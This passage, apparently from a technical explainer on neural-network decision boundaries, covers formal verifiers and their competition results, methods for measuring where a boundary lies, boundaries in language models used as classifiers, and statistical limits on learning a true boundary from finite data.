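If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, as is commonly believed, these theorems rule out a method that is quick for every network. They don't show how hard a particular trained network is to analyze, and it may be far easier than one built to encode a puzzle. They also don't rule out quick methods that sometimes answer "unknown". Because the theorems concern how difficulty grows with size, small cases can still be manageable.

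### What verifiers can handle

Verifiers are programs that try either to prove a property of a network or to find a counterexample. One way to do this is to consider each unit's on and off cases separately, but in the worst case this doubles the work with every unit. Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that treats the network as a system of linear equations and lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule. It repairs these units one at a time and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. They used it to prove several properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs. One property was that the network always answers "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

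Most leading verifiers now start with the range of allowed inputs and calculate, layer by layer, bounds that must contain each unit's value. If the bounds show that the correct label's logit is the largest for every allowed input, the property is proved. The simplest version treats units as independent, which can make the bounds much too wide. For the tent map with x between ¼ and ¾, it gives an output between −0.5 and 1.5, although the true range is 0.5 to 1. Splitting the interval at ½ makes the map affine on each half, and affine bounds then give the exact range. Too many splits bring back the original problem of having too many pieces to check, so verifiers have to choose them carefully.

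The annual competition for these programs shows how much they have improved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about the aircraft networks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each question had a 116-second time limit, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. Four tools also solved all 100 networks built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, so even puzzles of the kind used in the hardness proofs can be manageable at this size. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent.

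The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties tested on it, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. The description doesn't include the size of these changes, so it's hard to say how strong the result is. α,β-CROWN also settled 160 of 200 questions about residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Its developers designed this test and removed the images that were easy to verify.

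Size is not the only obstacle. Verification tools tried to prove that two small vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 weights, keep the same label when every colour value can change by one step on a scale of 255. α,β-CROWN proved this in 123 of 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the set mostly excludes images with known adversarial examples, so it may not expose a faulty verifier. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems. On a set of traffic-sign networks, where the allowed changes ranged from 1 to 15 steps, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

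The best evidence of what can be proved about ordinary test images comes from six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained to make proofs easier. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
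|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 2 steps, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but this may only reflect the time limit. If all the undecided images were safe, it would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. At 8 steps, the usual size in attacks on CIFAR-10, proofs cover only about a third of the test images, and the networks misclassify more than 40% of the unaltered images.

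Each of these proofs shows that a small box around one image contains no boundary, but not where the boundary runs outside the box. Verifiers can cover an entire input space when it has only a few dimensions. For example, three tools settled all twelve small networks for control tasks with two to six inputs. When the inputs are images with thousands of pixels, verifiers check only the region around one image at a time.

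### Features and boundaries

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a network. Many look for features, which are properties of the input, such as whiskers or pointed ears, that a unit or a combination of units responds to. (Several features can share the same units, which is known as superposition and is a possible cause of adversarial examples.) From a good account of the features, we can learn what a label depends on, but not where the evidence for two labels balances exactly, which is where the boundary lies.

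Suppose that p in the small network measures whiskers and q measures pointed ears. Knowing that both count towards "cat" is not enough to determine the label when p is 2 and q is 0.9. We also need the numbers 3, 4 and 10, which give a score of −0.4, so the label is "dog". These numbers define the exact boundary in terms of features, the line 3p + 4q = 10, but we still have to find out which pictures produce values of p and q on that line. In a deep network, this means tracing the line back through all the folds. The last step of the tent-map network is a simple rule ("cat" if the value is above ½), yet the boundary it defines corresponds to 1,024 separate points in the input.

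Small inaccuracies in an account of the features also matter most near the boundary. If its values for p and q are each off by up to 0.1, the score can be off by as much as 0.7. Where both units are on, the label is then uncertain within 0.14 units of the boundary. More layers can make this much worse. In the tent-map network, a change of 1/1024 in the input can move the output from 0 to 1.

In the networks built from logical formulas, every hidden unit has an exact description in plain language. At the corners, for example, a unit might be on when clause 7 is false. Someone could know all of these descriptions and still be unable to tell whether the network has a boundary at all.

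Features can still show that a boundary is misplaced without showing where it is. In the pneumonia project, the readable rule about asthma showed that the model would put some patients on the wrong side. A verifier's proof that small changes don't affect the label would not have revealed this, because a model can give the same answer for every slight variation of an asthmatic patient's record and still wrongly recommend outpatient treatment.

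## What can be measured of a boundary, and what has been found?

For images, verifiers check only a small box around one input at a time, so researchers have to measure where the boundary lies outside those boxes. Each measurement method covers only part of the input space, and the methods differ mainly in how many of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions they examine at once.

### Maps and slices

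The easiest way to draw a boundary is to project all the inputs onto a flat map and colour each point by its label. Paiton and colleagues list three faults of such maps: different inputs can land on the same spot, the distances between inputs change, and a spot can't be traced back to an input. Suppose each input consists of three numbers, and a classifier answers "cat" when the third is positive and "dog" otherwise. A map of the first two numbers mixes cats and dogs everywhere and shows no boundary, although the real boundary is a flat plane. A flat map of CIFAR-10 images discards 3,070 of their 3,072 dimensions.

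A slice is a plane cut through the input space, so every point on it is a real input and distances within it are correct. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes slices of ReLU networks exactly. It starts with a polygon in the chosen plane. Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into cells. Within a cell the first layer is affine, so the second layer's units also switch along straight lines there, which cut the cell into smaller ones. SplineCam repeats this for every layer, then draws the decision boundary by finding any line in each cell along which the logits tie.

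SplineCam can compute the exact regions in a two-dimensional slice of a network's input space because hyperplanes divide a plane into far fewer regions than they do the full space. Thirty-two hyperplanes can divide the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images into 4.3 billion regions, but a plane into at most 529. SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a network with one hidden layer and 8 million weights. For the much larger VGG-16, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000. SplineCam replaces max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging layers, so for a network that uses max-pooling, the slice is exact only for the altered version.

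Humayun and colleagues also viewed points on the boundary as images. Those between "top" and "trouser" in Fashion-MNIST were ambiguous, with features of both, as one would hope. Some of those between the digits 2 and 3 were plainly threes, so that part of the boundary was in the wrong place. This is direct evidence of an error, but a plane through three images contains only blends of those images, and few blends could occur naturally.

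A boundary can also move out of the plotted slice during training, even though the network still has one. In a network that learned to tell Egyptian cats from tabbies, the boundary hardly moved between epochs 50 and 100. By epoch 150 it had shifted suddenly and no longer appeared in one of the slices.

Even a slice centred on an image can make the boundary look much farther away than it is. Suppose the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is flat and 1 unit away. In a typical random plane through the image, the nearest point on the boundary is about 47 units away, because the plane spans only two of the 3,072 dimensions and is almost perpendicular to the shortest path.

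The choice of plane also affects how much structure a slice shows. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, found large, uniform regions with smooth edges in slices through CIFAR-10 images with shuffled pixels, and much more structure in slices through real images. They also proved that a network whose output varies gently enough is nearly constant over most of the input space, so a plane chosen at random is likely to show very little structure.

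### Searching for the nearest point

Search methods such as DeepFool can use all 3,072 dimensions, but each search finds only one boundary point. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) used such searches in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* to investigate whether each label has one connected region or many separate ones.

Researchers took two images that a network gave the same label and checked the straight line between them. If the midpoint had a different label, they moved it to the nearest point with the right one, then did the same for each half of the path until the whole path stayed inside the region with that label. They tried this on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images in CaffeNet, an early image classifier, and always found a path. The method also worked for 1,000 pairs in which one image showed something else but had been altered slightly to get the label, and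 for 1,000 pairs in which one image was altered noise.

This is good evidence for one large region per label, but not proof. The method checks only sampled points along each path, and even with 1,000 successes, up to about 0.3% of pairs could be unconnected. It could easily miss small, separate regions that contain few images. The regions also aren't convex. A straight line between two images of the same label stayed in the region about 80% of the time, but a random blend of five or more such images usually had a different label.

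A connected region can look fragmented in a slice. A horseshoe is one piece, but a cut across both arms shows two. So seeing several patches of "frog" in a plane doesn't mean that the network has several frog regions.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured how the boundary bends at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, with more negative curvature than positive. Many images shared the same curved directions. When the researchers calculated the 200 most curved directions from 100 training images and added noise to new images, noise within those directions changed far more labels than noise outside them. In the LeNet network, the part of an adversarial change that lay within these 200 directions was 0.64 times as long as the whole change, compared with 0.25 for random noise and 0.10 for the difference between two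 images. This helps explain how the straight line between two images can stay inside a region when a tiny adversarial change leaves it.

### Fifty directions around an image

A single nearest point does not show whether the boundary is close in one direction or in many, so Paiton and colleagues searched for a series of directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They used ten images per class, all of which the networks classified correctly. They tested two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in an ordinary version and an adversarially trained version, which was trained on altered images that kept their original labels.

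For each image x, the search looks for a change δ that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label, ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, and κ is a weight that the search adjusts as it runs. The first term favours changes that raise the loss, and the second favours short ones. The altered image must have a wrong label and valid pixel values, and δ must be perpendicular to every change already found. The first change points to the nearest boundary the search can find, and each later one points to the nearest in the remaining directions, up to 50 changes in total. The researchers then drew 100 random directions within the space spanned by the changes found so far and located the boundary along each by repeatedly halving an interval.

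The table shows for how many images out of 100 the search reached the boundary within a given distance. The counts come from the accuracies that the researchers report for one network of each kind. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.25, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
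|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, the boundary was within 0.25 of most images even in the tenth direction. The distance grew more and more slowly up to the fiftieth direction, with most of the growth in the first few. Changes to the image were hard to see even in the fiftieth direction, whereas in the adversarially trained network they became noticeable at about the twentieth. Between these directions, the distance mostly changed smoothly, though in some cases it was much larger.

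Finding fifty perpendicular directions that reach the boundary means that it bends substantially around the image. If the boundary were a single hyperplane, the first direction would run straight into it, and every direction at right angles to the first would run parallel to it and never reach it. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels, so nine flat pieces could account for nine directions in an exact search, but not fifty. Fifty is still few compared with the image's 3,072 dimensions, which fits what Fawzi and colleagues found, that the boundary is curved in a few directions and flat in the rest.

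The distances are upper limits, because the search may miss a nearer point. The search is also greedy, because it fixes each direction before looking for the next, and an early choice can rule out a better set. Missed points would only mean that the boundary is closer than reported, so they don't undermine the main finding. The averages for random directions, however, understate the distance to the boundary, because they leave out directions in which it lay beyond the valid pixel range. In some subspaces, this excluded up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network.

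On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, so not all image classifiers have a close boundary in fifty directions. Fifty directions are also only 1.6% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

### How strongly the boundary bends

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature with the shape operator, a matrix that gives how fast the direction perpendicular to a surface turns as one moves along the surface in any direction. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and a CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 of them at each point. They are all zero on a flat surface and all 0.1 on a sphere of radius 10. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by a projection onto a chosen subspace gives the curvature within that subspace.

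The calculation needs a smooth boundary, but a ReLU network's boundary has sharp folds, so the researchers trained networks with a smooth activation function instead, which hardly changed the networks' accuracy.

Paiton and colleagues also found errors in earlier formulas for curvature. On a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where the correct curvature is 0.1, one published formula was wrong by about 150,000 on average. Fawzi and colleagues used a formula of the same form, but their results may still be right, since Paiton and colleagues concede that earlier calculations may have worked for their intended cases. The new measurements also support the old conclusions. Ordinary networks again tended towards negative curvature near images, and the boundary was much more curved in the directions found by the search than in random ones.

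Adversarial training changed the boundary in three ways. It moved the boundary farther from the images, as the table shows. It made the boundary flatter, both next to the images and midway between them, although the difference was small in random directions. It also usually increased the variety of wrong labels near an image, measured by entropy. This is the least certain of the three effects, because variety rose for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50, most of all for deer, but for only six in the larger network, and for cats it rose in one network and fell in the other. Paiton and colleagues add that the labels near an image became less related to its meaning.

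The two architectures gave similar results when trained in the same way, even though their accuracy differed. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy does. However, they compared only residual convolutional networks, used only one trained network of each kind on CIFAR-10, and based the curvature results for the larger architecture on just ten images. Five repeated runs on MNIST gave very similar distances, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show what a very different architecture would do.

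### How much boundary there is

Two networks could have the same distance to the nearest boundary but very different amounts of boundary in total. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates this total, which for inputs with 3,072 dimensions is a 3,071-dimensional volume. The method scatters random points over a region and counts the share within a small distance ε of the boundary. The layer of space within ε of the boundary has a volume of about 2ε times the boundary's area, so the share is proportional to the amount of boundary. In a unit square crossed by a line of length 1, for example, about 2% of points are within 0.01 of the line. The accuracy depends on the number of points, not the number of dimensions, and 100,000 points were enough.

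Burfitt and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. They measured the boundary in boxes around training images and around points where the boundary crosses a straight line between two images of different classes.

In convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The researchers' summary, that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy, is too strong, because the volume between classes generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. More accurate convolutional networks therefore seem to have less boundary near their training images, but not less boundary everywhere.

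Fully connected networks followed no single pattern. On MNIST, the volume near the training images was again lowest at about the dropout rate that gave the best accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, that volume fell as dropout increased, and accuracy was best where the volume between classes was highest. Burfitt and colleagues note that the best accuracy always coincided with a turning point in one of the two measures, but both measures are noisy and can turn up or down, so such a match could easily arise by chance.

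The boxes also reach much farther from the images than the distances in the previous table. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a random point in a box differs from its image by up to 0.05 in each colour value, which puts it about 1.6 units away. Most boxes were four times as wide. The method therefore measures how much boundary surrounds heavily altered images. The researchers searched for that boundary with a quick one-step attack, which can miss some of it.

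### Do two training runs give the same boundary?

If the boundary depended heavily on the random starting weights, we could learn little about other networks by measuring one. Somepalli and colleagues compared networks at 2,500 points on each of 500 planes, with each plane passing through three random training images. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that two networks label the same way. The table shows the average score over repeated runs on CIFAR-10. SGD is ordinary gradient descent on small random batches, and SAM is an addition that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

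| Architecture | Same label, SGD | Same label, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% | 74.7% |

The boundaries were similar but not the same. Two ResNet-18 networks with an accuracy of 95.3% can differ on at most 9.4% of test images, because at least one must be wrong whenever they differ. On the planes they differed at 16.3% of points. Most of those points are blends with no correct label, so the training data did little to determine where the boundary should go there. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee higher reproducibility, as the MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the vision transformer but less reproducible. In *Robust Nonparametric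 Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) also note that models with similar test accuracy may compute different functions, and suggest comparing their score margins as well as their labels.

Width made a large difference, and the widest convolutional networks had the most reproducible boundaries. Somepalli and colleagues also varied the width of a ResNet-18 trained with a fifth of its labels wrong. When the network was just wide enough to fit the training data, its regions broke into many small fragments that changed from run to run. Its regions were much less fragmented at twice that width, and the standard ResNet-18 is more than six times as wide as the network that could just fit the data.

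The convolutional networks had very similar boundaries, but the vision transformer, the MLP-Mixer and fully connected networks differed from them and from one another. On a plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, for instance, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. This is compatible with Paiton and colleagues' finding that architecture matters little, because they compared two convolutional networks, the kind that Somepalli and colleagues also found to be alike. They also measured the boundary's distance from an image and its curvature, and two boundaries can be equally far from an image but lie in different places.

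### Language models as classifiers

In in-context learning, a language model classifies inputs by following labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models up to 256 examples, each with two numbers and a label, and asked for the label of a new pair. Because the input has only two dimensions, they could map the whole area around the examples with a 50 by 50 grid of queries, without losing information to projection. They also knew the true boundary.

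Six models, from a Llama model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-4o, produced ragged boundaries with scattered patches of the wrong label, even when a straight line separated the classes. A support vector machine, a classical method that finds the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of each class, produced a smooth boundary from the same kind of data. More examples improved the models' test accuracy, for two of them about as much as for the classical methods, but the patches remained. Larger models were generally more accurate but didn't have smoother boundaries.

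The boundary also depended on things that should not matter. Reordering the same 32 examples moved it, and swapping the meaningless label names "Foo" and "Bar" changed predictions. Storing the weights of Llama-2-7B with 4 bits each instead of 8 changed the predicted labels where the model was least certain.

Fine-tuning a model on 1,000 artificial classification tasks other than the one in the prompt made its boundary smoother, as long as the training changed the earlier or middle layers and not just the last one. The raggedness is therefore not a fixed property of the architecture. Fine-tuning on the examples from the prompt did not make the boundary smoother.

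These models are now old, and classifying coordinates given as text is unlike their usual tasks, so the results don't show how ragged the boundaries of current models are. For GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Zhao and colleagues used the generated label instead of the logits, so some of the patches could come from randomness in generation. Still, the results show that a classifier can score well on a test while making errors scattered among ordinary inputs, with no attacker involved.

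Even defining the boundary is harder when a model writes free text. *Decision Potential Surface* treats every possible response as a label, so the boundary consists of the prompts for which the two most probable responses tie. A version of Qwen-3 with 8 billion weights can produce roughly 10 to the power of 170,000 different responses, far too many to compare. The paper proposes sampling a limited number of responses to each prompt, taking the two most probable, and squaring the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The result is zero on the boundary and grows as one response becomes more probable relative to the other. It can be wrong if the sample misses one of the top two, though the paper derives limits on the error. Because prompts differ by whole words or characters, there may be no prompt that produces an exact tie, so the useful quantity in practice is how close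 a prompt comes to one.

Other researchers look for the decision inside the model. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) estimated how many dimensions the internal representations of 28 models occupied at each layer as the models answered multiple-choice questions. The number was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, where the representations became relevant to the answer. These estimates describe how a model arrives at a choice, but not which changes to a question would alter it.

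## Can a finite training set pin down the true boundary?

Measurements can locate a network's boundary without explaining why it runs there. The boundary can be wrong for three reasons, which statisticians call problems of approximation, estimation and optimisation: no setting of the weights produces the true boundary, the training examples fit many different boundaries equally well, or gradient descent ends at a worse boundary than the one the examples support. These problems need separate answers, because a network may be able to represent the true boundary even if no realistic number of examples could identify it. Theorems on these problems usually take the Bayes boundary as the true one.

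### Can a network represent it?

With enough units, a ReLU network can approximate almost any boundary. *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers* (Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2022) shows how many units are needed when the pieces of the boundary belong to the Barron class. A function in this class is a sum of waves, and the total of each wave's height times its frequency must stay below a fixed limit. The boundary can therefore have fast wiggles only if they are shallow.

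If the data are spread evenly, a network with three hidden layers and roughly d + N units can provably match the correct labels except on a share of inputs proportional to d^1.5/√N, where d is the number of input dimensions. If too much of the data lies near the boundary, there may be no useful bound.

Quadrupling N halves the bound in any dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, however, d^1.5 is about 170,000, so unless the unstated constant is small, N must exceed 29 billion before the bound falls below 1 and guarantees anything. Real networks work with far fewer units, so the theorem is a better guide to how the requirement grows than to how large it is.

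### How many examples does it take?

Statisticians use minimax rates to describe how hard something is to estimate. For a given class of possible boundaries, a method's worst-case error is its average error on the boundary it estimates worst. The minimax rate is how fast the best possible method's worst-case error falls as the number of examples, n, grows.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary*, work with a rate for smooth boundaries that Mammen and Tsybakov derived in 1999. The excess error, meaning the error rate above that of the Bayes classifier, falls in proportion to 1/nʳ, where

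r = β(κ + 1) / [β(κ + 2) + (d − 1)κ].

β measures smoothness, and is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function that describes the boundary. κ measures how clearly the two classes separate near the boundary. If the labels contain no noise, κ is infinite and the formula simplifies to r = β/(β + d − 1).

A rough calculation shows where the simpler formula comes from. Suppose β = 2 and the boundary is divided into patches of width h. A surface this smooth can bulge by about h² within a patch, so each bulge has a volume of about h^(d−1) × h², or h^(d+1). If h is small enough that n × h^(d+1) is about 1, a bulge contains one training example on average, and many contain none, so the data can't show whether the boundary bulges in those places. Together, the bulges on all the patches have a volume of about h², or n^(−2/(d+1)).

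| Input dimensions | r, for β = 2 and no noise | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 2/11 | 45 times |
| 100 | 2/101 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ times |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 2/3,073 | about 10⁴⁶² times |

The training set needs examples near most of the patches, and the number of patches grows exponentially with the dimension, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

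Label noise changes the numbers but not the conclusion. With κ = 1, which means roughly that the labels become more certain in proportion to the distance from the boundary, r is 4/7 in two dimensions and 4/3,077 in 3,072. (The second value is higher than without noise because excess error counts a mistake only lightly where the correct label is close to a coin toss.)

### Assumptions that avoid the curse

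The smooth-boundary rate limits every method, including deep learning. Networks evidently learn from far fewer examples than that rate requires, so real boundaries must be easier to learn than the hardest smooth ones. Theorists have proposed several ways they might be easier.

One is that the boundary belongs to the Barron class. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks*, found that the best possible exponent for noise-free labels is then

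1 / (1 + 2d/(2 + d)).

The exponent is 1/2 in two dimensions and about 1/3 in thousands of dimensions, so halving the error never takes more than about eight times as much data. Their earlier work with Caragea had guaranteed an exponent of only 1/4, at which halving the error takes 16 times as much data. No algorithm can beat the new rate in general, and they proved that fitting a deep network of a suitable size comes close to it.

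Petersen and Voigtlaender consider the assumption natural because the class of an input should depend, locally, on only a few of its features. But learning becomes impossible with a small change to the assumption, which is to let the boundary be the set of inputs where some Barron function equals zero, instead of building it from pieces that are graphs of such functions. However a finite set of points is labelled, some smooth function is positive at the points with one label and negative at the others. If that function exceeds the limit on its waves, multiplying it by a small enough positive number brings it under the limit without moving the boundary. The limit therefore excludes no labelling, and no number of examples guarantees a good classifier.

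The true boundary may instead be the boundary of a small ReLU network. Hu, Shang and Cheng (2020), in *Sharp Rate of Convergence for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, proved that a learner using a network at least as large then achieves an exponent of 2/3, or 1 if the two classes never overlap. Neither exponent depends on the dimension, but the bound also includes a factor of order (log n)^(d²), where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension. With ten dimensions and a million examples, this factor is about 10¹¹⁴, whereas n^(−2/3) is 1/10,000. The bound therefore guarantees nothing unless the training set is vastly larger.

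The data may also have fewer effective dimensions than the input has numbers. Hu, Liu and colleagues showed that the best rate can depend on this smaller number instead. Salvatore and colleagues' estimates for the classes of CIFAR-10 were about 10 and 20. If we could use these in place of d in the formula for β = 2, halving the error would take 45 times as much data with 10 dimensions and about 1,400 times as much with 20, which is still a lot but far less than the full input dimension would require.

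However, the assumption that makes learning feasible, that all the images lie on a low-dimensional surface, also means that examples can identify the boundary only on that surface.

### What a low error rate leaves open

All these rates measure the share of inputs a classifier gets wrong, not the largest distance between its boundary and the true one. Suppose the inputs fill a cube in 100 dimensions with sides of length 1, and the learned boundary matches the true one except for a spike 1 unit long and 0.1 units wide. The spike crosses the whole cube but takes up only 10⁻⁹⁹ of its volume, so it has practically no effect on the error rate. The true boundary may be too smooth to have such spikes, but a network's boundary need not be equally smooth.

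In some settings, a learner can get a perfect score and still mislabel whole regions. *Statistical learnability of smooth boundaries via pairwise binary classification* (Waida and Kanamori, 2025) studies learners that see pairs of inputs marked as similar or dissimilar, but never the label of a single input. Swapping the labels of two regions doesn't change the correct answer for any pair, so the data can show where the boundaries run but not which label belongs to which region. To prove that a learner can recover both, Waida and Kanamori had to restrict it in advance to networks close enough to the right answer to exclude such swaps. Even with this restriction, the rate is subject to the curse of dimensionality. Under the most favourable noise condition, its exponent is the same β/(β + d − 1) as before.

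The theorems also tend to assume a fitting procedure that nobody can run at scale. Hu, Liu and colleagues analyse the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, and finding it is NP-hard. Petersen and Voigtlaender use the hinge loss, which penalises every example with a score margin below 1 and is easier to work with. But they still assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent on a deep network is not guaranteed to do. Gradient descent is also biased towards certain boundaries among those that fit the data, such as ones with large margins, so it can reach a different boundary from the one in the theorem.

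### An ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong

Checking a learned boundary against the true one requires a problem in which both have a known formula, such as the concentric spheres from the first section, with radii 1 and 1.3. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used these spheres in 500 dimensions in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Any boundary that stays between the two spheres separates them perfectly.

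Their "quadratic network" has one hidden layer, squares the output of each hidden unit and adds up the squares. After a suitable rotation of the input, its score is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where the z's are the rotated coordinates and the α's depend on the weights. The boundary, where this score is zero, is an ellipsoid that crosses axis i at a distance of 1/√αᵢ from the centre. It stays between the spheres if every α is between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1.

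After training on a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, yet 325 of its 500 α's were outside the permitted range (a figure caption in the same paper gives 394). Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ from the α's. At that rate, the network would probably make no errors even on a billion billion test points.

Errors are this rare because the squared length of a random point on a sphere is spread over all 500 axes. Each squared coordinate is a small part of the total, so the score depends mostly on the average of the α's. Suppose that half of the α's are 1.2 and the other half 0.4, so every one is wrong. Their average is 0.8, near the middle of the permitted range. A random point on the inner sphere scores about 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and one on the outer sphere about 1.69 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.35, so both get the right label. Fewer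 than one random point in 10¹⁶ is mislabelled. But the ellipsoid cuts inside the inner sphere along 250 axes, at 0.91 from the centre, and extends beyond the outer sphere along the other 250, to 1.58.

Limited data were part of the cause. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on a constant stream of 50 million new examples, every α ended up in the permitted range. The training objective also contributed. In another run, they started the network with a perfect boundary and continued training. The average loss fell, but the loss at the worst points rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps they could find errors again. Cross-entropy rewards extra confidence on typical points, even if gaining it moves the boundary across rare ones.

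A network can pass such a test even if it cannot represent a correct boundary. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units ignores at least half of the input directions, so it always misclassifies the points of the outer sphere that lie along them. Yet after training, its estimated error rate was only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

The problem is not specific to quadratic networks. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, also made no errors on 20 million test points. A search guided by the gradient nevertheless found points on the spheres that it misclassified. In one plane through the centre, it got the entire outer circle wrong. The same kind of search found no errors in networks trained in fewer than 100 dimensions, although it could have missed some. (Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on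 how far such errors can be from a typical point, given the error rate.)

Spheres are an extreme case because every direction matters equally. Photographs vary much more in some directions than others, so the exact numbers don't carry over to images. The same mechanism could still operate in image classifiers, because any classifier that adds up many small pieces of evidence can get most of them slightly wrong and have the errors cancel on typical inputs.

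### Places without training data

The spheres are also a favourable case because every part of them had some chance of supplying training examples. Panahi and colleagues give conditions under which unlimited data would identify the Bayes boundary exactly. The network must be able to represent the true probability of each label, those probabilities must vary continuously, training must reach the lowest possible average loss, and the data must have a positive density everywhere in the input space. The result follows because cross-entropy at any single input is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities there. Photographs don't meet the density condition, because they occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. However many photographs the network trains on, it gets no data from the rest of that space.

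Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, examined what can go wrong when a classifier trains on computer-generated inputs and then has to label real ones, with the same rule determining the correct labels in both cases. Their theorems don't depend on how the training inputs were produced, so they also apply to a classifier trained on photographs from one country and used in another.

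Synthetic data work well when they cover everything that occurs in the real data. If no kind of real input is more than ten times rarer in the synthetic data, the bound on the excess error increases by a factor of at most √10 (about 3.2). As the training set grows, the bound still shrinks at the same rate. If there is no limit on how many times rarer an input can be, but the average square of that ratio is finite, a guarantee still holds, but the exponent in its rate is halved.

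If the synthetic data miss some of the real inputs, a flexible enough network can be nearly perfect on the synthetic data and as wrong as possible on the missed inputs. This can happen even when the two kinds of input are extremely close together. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (u, v) and the correct label is the sign of u. All the synthetic inputs have v = 0, and all the real ones have v = 0.001. A classifier that uses the sign of u when v is below 0.0005, and the opposite sign when v is above it, labels every synthetic input correctly and every real input incorrectly. No test that uses only synthetic inputs can distinguish this classifier from a perfect one, even with unlimited data.

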